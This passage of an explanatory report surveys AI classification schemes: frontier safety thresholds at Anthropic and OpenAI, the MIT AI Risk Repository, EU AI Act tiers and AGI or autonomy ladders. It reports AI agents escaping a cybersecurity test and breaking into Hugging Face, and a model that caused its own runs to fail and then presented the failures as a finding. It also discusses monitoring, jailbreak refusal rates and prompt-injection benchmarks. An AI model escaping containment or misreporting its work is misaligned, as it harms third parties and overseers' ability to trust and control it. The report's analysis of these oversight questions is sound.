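The rest of the policy still depends on classifying models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. Some of Anthropic's promises about how it will respond to competitors apply only when it has such a model or will soon have one. If the company has met the threshold but no current model has, it is unclear when these promises take effect. Anthropic said it was still evaluating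 the implications, and its policy page still listed the July version as current on December 2.

A forecast can at least turn out to be wrong. If Anthropic published its measure of progress and the rate it expects, outsiders could check in a year whether progress had doubled.

### OpenAI's Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI reached a clearer decision about a model called Astra, which it designated as Critical for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to receive this designation. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.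 OpenAI had said on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence gathered in between. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

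Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because a developer can safely have a model attempt the dangerous act itself. Experts learned within weeks whether Astra had broken out of the browser's protections. OpenAI still had to use judgment, since its definition refers to "many" systems and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. But those tests were much closer to the ability the threshold describes than a biology quiz is to making a weapon.

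Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI paused work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. The possible rating and a break-in at another company, described below, led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks and delay its largest planned training run until August 28. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

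OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. But it continued some work on Astra while it was undecided about whether the model was Critical, then announced on the same day that it was and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had made "cannot rule out" a third category between High and Critical, in which it took many of the precautions but did not fully halt development. This was a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but the 2025 framework included only the other two levels.

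#### An incident below the line

In July, before OpenAI raised its concerns about Astra, agents running on other OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was the first model to be rated Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development, so the models involved in the break-in were below that level.

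*OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the conditions in which OpenAI ran the model mattered at least as much as the model's rating. One incident cannot show how well the ratings predict harm, but it is a rare chance to compare them with actual harm.

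#### The unfinished revision

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to go beyond its current approach. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. This arrangement fits the lesson of the break-in, which happened long before any release. But the document sets no new thresholds, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised framework by early December.

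### Google DeepMind's alerts

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the early-warning alert for the company's first cybersecurity level but had not reached the level itself. The company also took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it thought might have enough knowledge to set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

An alert gives a company a definite step to take before it is sure that a model has reached the level. OpenAI had to improvise such a step with Astra. The uncertainty remains, because someone must still decide when a model that set off the alert has reached the level.

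### Why a company might not declare a threshold reached

Expensive consequences give a company a reason to avoid declaring that it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic used this as an argument for rewriting its own policy. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, and avoiding the declaration could have misled the public about the risk. Staff can avoid a declaration without lying by asking for one more test when the evidence is ambiguous.

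Anthropic's record fits this explanation fairly well. It was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and it did so without being sure that its models needed them. For the higher levels, Anthropic noted that the research organization RAND considers its strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible", and that the safeguards Anthropic had planned might be impossible without action by other companies and governments. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching those levels. Version 3 dropped the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable, and less than nine months later Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met. AI progress was also speeding up during those months, so the order of events does not prove that dropping the promise made the declaration easier.

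OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence on the other side, because the company spent money and delayed its own research over a threshold it could have kept calling uncertain. Companies can also have reasons to announce reaching a threshold. A powerful model attracts customers, and a company selling shares must tell investors about serious risks, which may help explain why Anthropic's determination appeared in a prospectus.

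Anthropic suggests that the best remedy is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Its own reviewers cannot make those decisions yet. METR could publish its disagreement with the August report, but Anthropic's leaders decided whether the company had met the threshold.

### What worked

The ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest success. Anthropic said that having to meet the standard pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It did this at a reasonable cost, and some other companies added similar classifiers for biological weapons. A threshold can evidently motivate useful work even when nobody is sure whether a model has crossed it.

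*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. As a result, the company raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". During the gap, anyone who relied on the name "ASL-3" would have thought the protection was more complete than it was.

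Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive as they studied it. They worried that without the pause commitment Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. However, Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, promised regular risk reports that also cover models it uses only internally, and published a list of non-binding safety goals.

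They concluded that it is better to admit the limits of a promise than to leave in place one that the company would not follow. The pause had always been conditional, because a footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Even if they are right, the value of the change depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next. The risk reports have already been useful in one respect, because they gave METR specific claims to dispute.

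### Adoption question 5

Developers responded to contrary evidence by revising their schemes, and Anthropic did so unusually quickly. Its log lists eight revisions in less than three years, often with an account of what had gone wrong. The publisher of the Myers-Briggs, by comparison, has kept its 16 types for decades. Anthropic still uses ASL numbers to describe its current safeguards, but no longer to define those that future models will need. It found that listing specific controls in advance was "overly rigid", and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe.

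Arguments are more flexible than levels but harder to compare. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. Two companies with the same ASL number would at least have claimed to meet the same requirements.

Most of the evidence behind these revisions concerned whether anyone could apply the thresholds consistently. Developers have learned much less about whether models above a threshold cause more harm than models below it, partly because they add safeguards when a model gets close. Lawmakers acted before the main doubts were public. California's law requiring developers to describe their thresholds was five months old when Anthropic reported that its own thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous.

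## Lists of AI risks and legal risk tiers

Frontier safety frameworks deal with a few severe dangers. Organizations that want to consider everything that might go wrong with AI use longer lists of risks. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into legal risk tiers. A list can fail by leaving out a risk or by having categories that people cannot tell apart. Legal tiers fail if two competent people would put the same system in different tiers.

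### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland first published in August 2024. They collected and merged other people's lists of risks rather than looking for new ones. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *The AI Risk Repository*.

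In April 2024 the researchers searched for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. After following up citations and asking experts, they had 17,288 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the researchers stopped reading when relevant ones stopped appearing, which left 9,343 unread. The software had ranked one paper they already knew to be important several thousand places below where they stopped. When they switched to a different ranking model, the paper came up within the first two records. Forty-three documents qualified, and the researchers have since added 31 that people recommended, making 74.

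The list contains 1,725 risks, each copied from its source in the original wording. An entry can be as broad as "privacy risks" or as narrow as a model leaking sensitive information, and the same danger can appear many times. The total therefore reflects how much people have written about AI risks rather than the number of separate risks.

The researchers then sorted the entries in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Their Domain Taxonomy has seven broad domains, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. They built each one by trying to sort a sample of risks with an existing taxonomy and changing its categories until the risks fitted. For the Domain Taxonomy, they started with six kinds of risk from language models that Laura Weidinger and colleagues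 at DeepMind had listed in 2022. Many entries about technical failures did not fit, so the MIT team added a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations".

Two researchers agreed on 21 of 23 trial records when deciding which documents to consider. But only one person coded each risk, discussing some with the team. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks into the categories.

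People use the categories widely anyway. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, counts more than 360 citations and 370,000 website users. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, drew on the Repository for its own risk taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes MIT's among those the database applies to reported harms. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes joint work with MIT to map more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks.

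### Why a merged list can inherit gaps

Merging lists helps, because the average document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 20. An organization that relied on any one document would have missed at least four. A merged list still omits any risk that none of its sources include.

The chance that every list misses the same risk depends on how independent the lists are. Suppose each list has an 80% chance of missing some risk. If 74 lists were written independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.8^74, or about one in 15 million. If they were all copied from five independent originals and added nothing, it would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The real lists fall somewhere in between. Their authors read each other's work, and the MIT team chose Weidinger's taxonomy as a starting point partly because it was among the most cited. The team also excluded non-English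 and single-industry documents, which might have included different risks.

Only 7% of the documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems themselves, while more than three-quarters covered AI system safety. Many experts may have independently recognized the importance of safety, or they may have copied each other, as happened with the irrigation figures.

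The Repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is. To fill that gap, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. *New paper*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong, confirms that the 24 risks were the categories of MIT's own taxonomy. Such ratings can help a government decide what to work on first, but rating a fixed set of categories gives experts little opportunity to point out a missing one.

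### One incident in three lists

Two other influential lists are shorter. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large panel of experts wrote for governments, sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess. The closest matches are roughly as follows.

| MIT domain | International AI Safety Report | Code of Practice |
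|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Malfunctions (bias) | None |
| Privacy and security | Systemic risks (privacy) | None |
| Misinformation | Malfunctions (unreliable output) | None |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious use | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | No heading of its own | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Systemic risks (jobs, market concentration, environment) | None |
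| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malfunctions (loss of control, unreliable output) | Loss of control |

The Code is narrower because it covers only large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories must also look for other such risks, so a blank in the table does not exempt them from considering a risk.

OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and each list would classify the break-in differently. MIT's coders put each risk in the single most relevant category. For the break-in, that is probably "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although "multi-agent risks" is defensible. MIT's subdomain for cyberattacks covers only people who use AI to attack others, so someone who counted cyberattacks using MIT's categories could miss one of the best-known AI cyberattacks of 2026. In the International AI Safety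 Report, the break-in is a loss of control and so a malfunction, while cyberattacks come under malicious use. Under the Code, it is relevant to both loss of control and cyber offence, and a developer would have to assess both.

### Testing whether the lists leave anything out

One way to look for gaps in a list of risks is to have someone label examples without seeing the list. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used an AI model to do this for the ten categories of AI risk they had devised for a study of 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. They gave the model 100 passages about AI risk and let it make up its own labels. It succeeded with 96 and produced 107 labels. Many were near-duplicates, and the researchers merged the labels by hand into eight themes. Six themes matched existing categories, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, were close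 to existing ones. Jaworski and Sutton concluded that they had not left out any major theme present in the sample.

However, four of their ten categories never appeared: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact and national security. The last two are rare, each appearing in under 3% of the 2025 reports, so a small sample could easily miss them. But when the model was given the fixed list, it found operational failures in 24% of the 2025 reports, more than half of those that mentioned any AI risk. Their absence from the free labels suggests that the model's answers depended on which categories it was offered, or that the category disappeared when the researchers merged the labels.

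The passages also came from only 15 large companies, and the researchers who merged the labels were checking their own categories. Annual reports are a poor place to look for harm. Jaworski and Sutton reviewed every passage that the model had tagged as describing past harm and found only four reports that described incidents AI had caused.

#### Comparing lists with reported incidents

Another approach is to compare the risks people write down with the harms that occur. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. About 64,000 had a section on risks. The researchers used an AI model to sort these risks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into MIT's seven domains. They compared both with the 967 risks then in MIT's Repository. The table shows the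 share of each source that fell into five of the domains.

| MIT domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failures made up most of the rest. Rao and colleagues concluded that both groups overlooked fraud, manipulation and misinformation.

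The gap for developers is large, but the percentages do not measure quite the same thing. A list that mentions fraud once and pollution five times does not imply that pollution will be five times as common. The developers' figures also include duplicates. Because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, a few popular templates could strongly affect the totals.

The incidents are a biased sample too. The database relies mainly on news stories, which are much more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than an applicant who never learns why software rejected her. Slides from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps* include a note that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Rao and colleagues take this underreporting into account when they defend researchers' interest in social and environmental harms, which build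 up slowly and are hard to trace to AI. The mix of incidents also changes quickly. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all reported incidents but 57% of those from 2025.

#### A list made for the workplace

A general list may cover a danger in a category too broad to be of much use. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work. They used an AI model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong in 2,078 job tasks, and added 233 real incidents and failures. They sorted these into 15 categories and looked for each category in ten established classifications, including MIT's.

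Nine of the ten classifications fully covered discrimination. None fully covered strategic failures or operational failures, such as a disrupted workflow, and most did not cover them at all. The researchers judged the matches themselves, and general classifications were always likely to do badly against categories drawn from job tasks. The method's imagined scenarios also missed geopolitical and security risks, which La Malfa and colleagues added as a category only because of the real incidents.

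They also asked 26 workers to classify five scenarios each, using the new taxonomy, an older one for generative AI, and MIT's seven domains. With each taxonomy, workers found a fitting category at least 96% of the time. But under MIT's taxonomy, 52% of their choices were one domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which the MIT team had added for risks that did not fit Weidinger's list. A company can therefore fit nearly all its risks into a taxonomy and still learn little about how they differ. MIT's 24 subdomains might have separated the scenarios better. Workers rated the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than the one for generative AI, at 5.75 against 5.46 out of 7. All the scenarios came from workplaces, which gave the new taxonomy an advantage. The match rates also measure only how often workers found a fitting category, not whether they agreed with each other.

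### Do agent-safety benchmarks rank models consistently?

Developers often test for a listed risk with a benchmark. If "agent safety" is a single property, a model that does well on one safety benchmark for AI agents should usually do well on others.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 40 benchmarks and reports the results of running 12 models on four of them. The four cover three kinds of risk: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails, and breaking rules in pursuit of a goal. Their rankings of the models showed no sign of agreement. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10, and four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average.

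This result undermines general claims that one model is "safer" than another, because the order may depend on the benchmark. It does not show that any of the benchmarks is bad, since a model could be good at refusing criminals and still be easily fooled by a malicious email. With only 12 models, the study could have missed a modest amount of agreement. A more direct test of the categories would compare several benchmarks for the same risk. If those disagreed too, at least some of them would be measuring something other than the risk they are named for.

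### The EU AI Act's tiers

People usually draw the AI Act's tiers as a pyramid, with unacceptable risk at the top, then high, limited and minimal risk, but the legal text is less tidy. Article 5 bans certain practices. Article 6 makes a system high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Article 50 requires transparency about some AI systems. For example, people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. For all other systems, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

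Unlike the layers of a pyramid, the duties can overlap. A chatbot that screens job applicants can be high-risk and also have to tell people it is a machine. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI models apply the law, sorts systems into four levels but notes that the Act does not clearly define the limited and minimal ones. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) counts only three levels: unacceptable, high and minimal. The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules outside the pyramid. In practice, the boundary of the high-risk tier matters most, since Bird & Bird's *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems* counts 30 articles on that tier and one each on banned practices and transparency.

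*It's complicated* (2025) explains that the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Nobody calculates either to place a system in a tier, but lawmakers judged in advance which uses were dangerous and listed them. Before the European Commission adds a use to Annex III, it must find that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The original list is therefore the standard for later additions, and a mistake in it could carry over to them.

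#### How consistently people classify systems

In March 2023, before the law was final, the German organization appliedAI tested the draft rules on 106 AI systems used in business. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) reported that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These results are now mostly of historical value. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 analysis did not include a later exception in Article 6(3), under which some systems with a use listed in Annex III are not classed as high-risk. It also says that most of the systems were industrial and that some were described in too little detail to classify.

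The appliedAI Institute for Europe has since classified 628 German AI startups by their riskiest product, using legal experts and an AI model, with people checking the results. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports that 69 cases (11%) remained inconclusive. Of the other 559, 25% were high-risk, 26% had transparency duties, 48% were low-risk and none was prohibited. Between 23% and 34% of all the startups would be high-risk, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved. The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% is encouraging, but the samples and methods differed, so clearer law may not be the reason. Both studies also recorded only one organization's uncertainty, so they don't show how often different firms would reach the same answer.

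In a small pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently assigned ten incidents to the Act's tiers. Their agreement on the tiers was 0.56, measured with a version of kappa (the statistic used in the DSM-5 field trials) that gives partial credit for near misses. Their agreement on how severe the harm was came out lower, at 0.31. Four of the eight AI models in the pilot agreed with the reviewers' final answers on the tiers less often than chance would predict. The best model matched the reviewers' level of agreement with each other after the researchers clarified its instructions, but they tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. All these figures are very rough because the pilot included so few incidents.

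Agreement was higher in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), where four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three types and reached a kappa of 0.69. But they were classifying the law's requirements, not AI systems. The raters also had similar professional backgrounds, and the study cautions that their agreement shows consistency rather than a correct reading of the law. Businesses may find classification harder than these raters did. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners using an online classification tool, calls applying the rules "far from straightforward".

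#### The tiers as conventions

Defenders of the tiers can reply that lawmakers had to decide who must keep records, test for bias and arrange human oversight, and were not trying to discover natural divisions among AI systems. With a fixed list, a company can learn what it must do before it sells anything, whereas a calculation of risk would lead to prolonged disputes about the numbers. Lawmakers may also ban a practice because it violates people's rights, even if nobody can estimate how often it would cause harm.

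The certainty a fixed list gives companies is a good defense against the complaint that no sharp gap in risk separates the tiers. But a company that cannot tell which side of the line it is on does not get that certainty. Incident data do not show whether the line is in the right place either. MIT's tracker puts 35% of reported incidents in the high-risk tier and 3% in the unacceptable one, but nobody knows how many systems in each tier are in use, an AI model assigned the tiers, and news outlets report some kinds of incident more than others.

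### The adoption questions for lists and tiers

Organizations adopted both schemes before anyone had properly tested them. The first version of the Repository came out almost two years before MIT's pilot validation study, which had two reviewers, and its makers still plan a larger one. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before appliedAI tested the tiers on real systems.

The Repository's makers are frank about its limits, but they and others sometimes promote it with less caution. Their website describes their data and frameworks as "authoritative" and carries a testimonial calling the Repository a "one-stop shop". In their paper, they recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for "comprehensive risk consideration", although they also say that new kinds of risk will emerge. The pyramid of risk tiers used to depict the AI Act doesn't show the overlaps and exceptions in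 the text.

MIT gives the Repository away, so its makers gain citations and influence rather than sales. They ran the pilot themselves, and the paper discloses that two of its authors work for a company that evaluates AI risks. La Malfa and colleagues likewise tested their own taxonomy against its rivals. Difficult legal categories create work for lawyers and compliance advisers, who produce much of the practical writing about the tiers.

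No law requires anyone to use MIT's categories, though other organizations have built them into their databases and software. Companies in Europe, however, cannot opt out of the AI Act's tiers.

Both schemes have changed in response to problems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions in 16 months, and the number of subdomains has grown from 23 to 24. The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk tier in May 2026, with examples from various sectors, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect in July, while some of the technical standards meant to explain its requirements were overdue. Companies will have to reclassify their systems as the rules change.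 Researchers could then ask several firms to classify the same systems under the old and new guidance and see whether agreement improves.

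## Levels of general intelligence and autonomy

Risk lists and legal tiers sort dangers and uses of AI. Other schemes rank AI systems themselves, by how capable they are or how much they do without supervision. Four of the best-known ladders have these levels:

| Level | Driving automation (SAE) | Artificial general intelligence (Google DeepMind researchers) | OpenAI | AI agents, by the user's role |
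|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | No AI | | |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Emerging | Chatbots | Operator |
| 2 | Partial | Competent | Reasoners | Collaborator |
| 3 | Conditional | Expert | Agents | Consultant |
| 4 | High | Exceptional | Innovators | Approver |
| 5 | Full | Superhuman | Organizations | Observer |

### The driving levels

The engineering body SAE International first issued its levels of driving automation in 2014, and a feature's level rises as it takes over more of the driving. At Level 1 it controls steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such backup within its conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a person could. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation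 Systems* (2021) sets no test for any level, and manufacturers assign the level according to how they designed the feature to work.

The SAE levels gave engineers, companies and regulators a shared vocabulary. The US Department of Transportation used them in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, and Heavy Duty Trucking called SAE J3016 the de facto global standard. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, recounts that the standard began with technical terms and only later gave more attention to the people in the car.

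People also misread the numbers, taking every level for a degree of self-driving. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) says that one aim of the 2021 revision was to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. SAE had already redrawn its chart in two colors to separate the levels that need human supervision from those that do not. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) says the main change in 2021 was a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

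A higher level of driving automation does not include everything a lower one can do. A shuttle that drives itself around a few streets can be Level 4, while a Level 2 feature may work on highways across a continent. The levels are a useful convention for deciding who must watch the road, but they don't rank cars by how well they drive.

### Three ladders for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) based its levels on the SAE levels. A system's level depends on how many people it outperforms. A Level 1 system does at least as well as an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 begin at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. Narrow systems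 are rated on a specific task or set of tasks, and general systems on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT a Level 1 general system, although it had reached Level 2 for short essays and simple coding.

*Levels of AGI* proposes no benchmark and leaves open which tasks to include and what share of them a general system must pass. According to the paper, that share is likely to be very high but below 100%. The exact figure could greatly affect a system's level. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on eight tasks out of ten and matches an unskilled person on the other two. It is at Level 4 if it has to pass 80% of the tasks, but at Level 1 if it has to pass 90%.

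Google DeepMind researchers have since called the levels a first step. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard to communicate progress or govern AI well. It proposes measuring systems against a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities.

OpenAI showed its five levels to employees in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as systems that can converse, solve problems at a human level, take actions, aid in invention and do the work of an organization. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI considered itself to be at Level 1 and close to Level 2, and that Level 3 systems would act for a user over several days. None of these descriptions specifies a test. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, since OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of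 humanity. In a post quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024), OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" and promised to share more soon. It does not seem to have published a fuller version, and it bases its safety decisions on the separate thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes the ladder for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. An agent's level rises as its developer designs it to need less from its user. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent asked to study the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 1, the user plans the work and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports on request. At Level 3, the agent plans and does the research but consults the user about which topics to pursue. At Level 5, the user can only watch. Feng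 and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's level, but they offer only early ideas about how to test it.

Companies can already use these levels to set rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for agents that organizations build for their own use, and requires stricter controls at higher levels. It also traces such scales back beyond SAE's levels to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely.

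"A Level 3 agent" means little unless the speaker names the ladder, because different ladders use the same numbers and words for different things. Morris and colleagues have a second ladder, for autonomy, on which the AI is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3. On the ladder by Feng and colleagues, the user is a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes both ladders. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) adds another ladder, with levels numbered from 0 to 4.

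Some scales do have numerical tests. To reach the second of five levels in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system must, among other things, use at least three tools with 60% success when conditions change slightly. Testers can check whether a system meets that threshold, but they would still need evidence that 60% is a better threshold than 40% or 80%.

### Whether progress runs along one line

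A ladder of levels implies that progress follows a single order, so a system at one level can do whatever the lower levels require. Business stage models made a similar claim about companies. For a single task, the claim is true of the percentile levels by definition, because anyone in the top 1% is also in the top 10%. It may be false across many tasks, and OpenAI's levels do not measure the same thing from one step to the next. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can help scientists make discoveries but cannot hold a conversation.

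Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. A Level 5 agent may therefore be less capable than a Level 1 agent.

#### The common factor in benchmark scores

If general capability can be measured on a single scale, models that do well on one benchmark should usually do well on others. Researchers test this by using factor analysis to see how few underlying factors can explain the scores. They used the same method to test Maslow's list of needs.

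One factor often explains most of the variation in models' test scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests. The figure was 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The last study compares its figure with the 40% to 60% of variation in people's scores that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence.

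These percentages are not directly comparable. The 90% comes from principal component analysis, which, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, mixes noise specific to each benchmark with the ability they share. The number of benchmarks matters too. If p benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

With five benchmarks, a share of 90% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, but even five unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 20%.

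Other studies have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, but up to three were stronger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) kept five factors.

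There is good evidence for a strong common factor, but it is less clear what the factor represents. A sample that mixes small, old models with large, new ones will produce a common factor almost automatically, just as scores on different tests would all rise with age in a group of children aged 5 to 15. Ilić and Gignac asked whether their factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models had learned in training.

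Factor analysis also detects only differences between models. If every model fails a task, the scores on it don't vary, so factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share. And a single factor would not justify dividing models into levels, since the factor could be continuous.

#### Models with uneven abilities

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

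In an earlier round, published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warned in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this did not mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing a person, because they might have met the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that needed judgment. The tasks all came from one organization, so the results might differ elsewhere.

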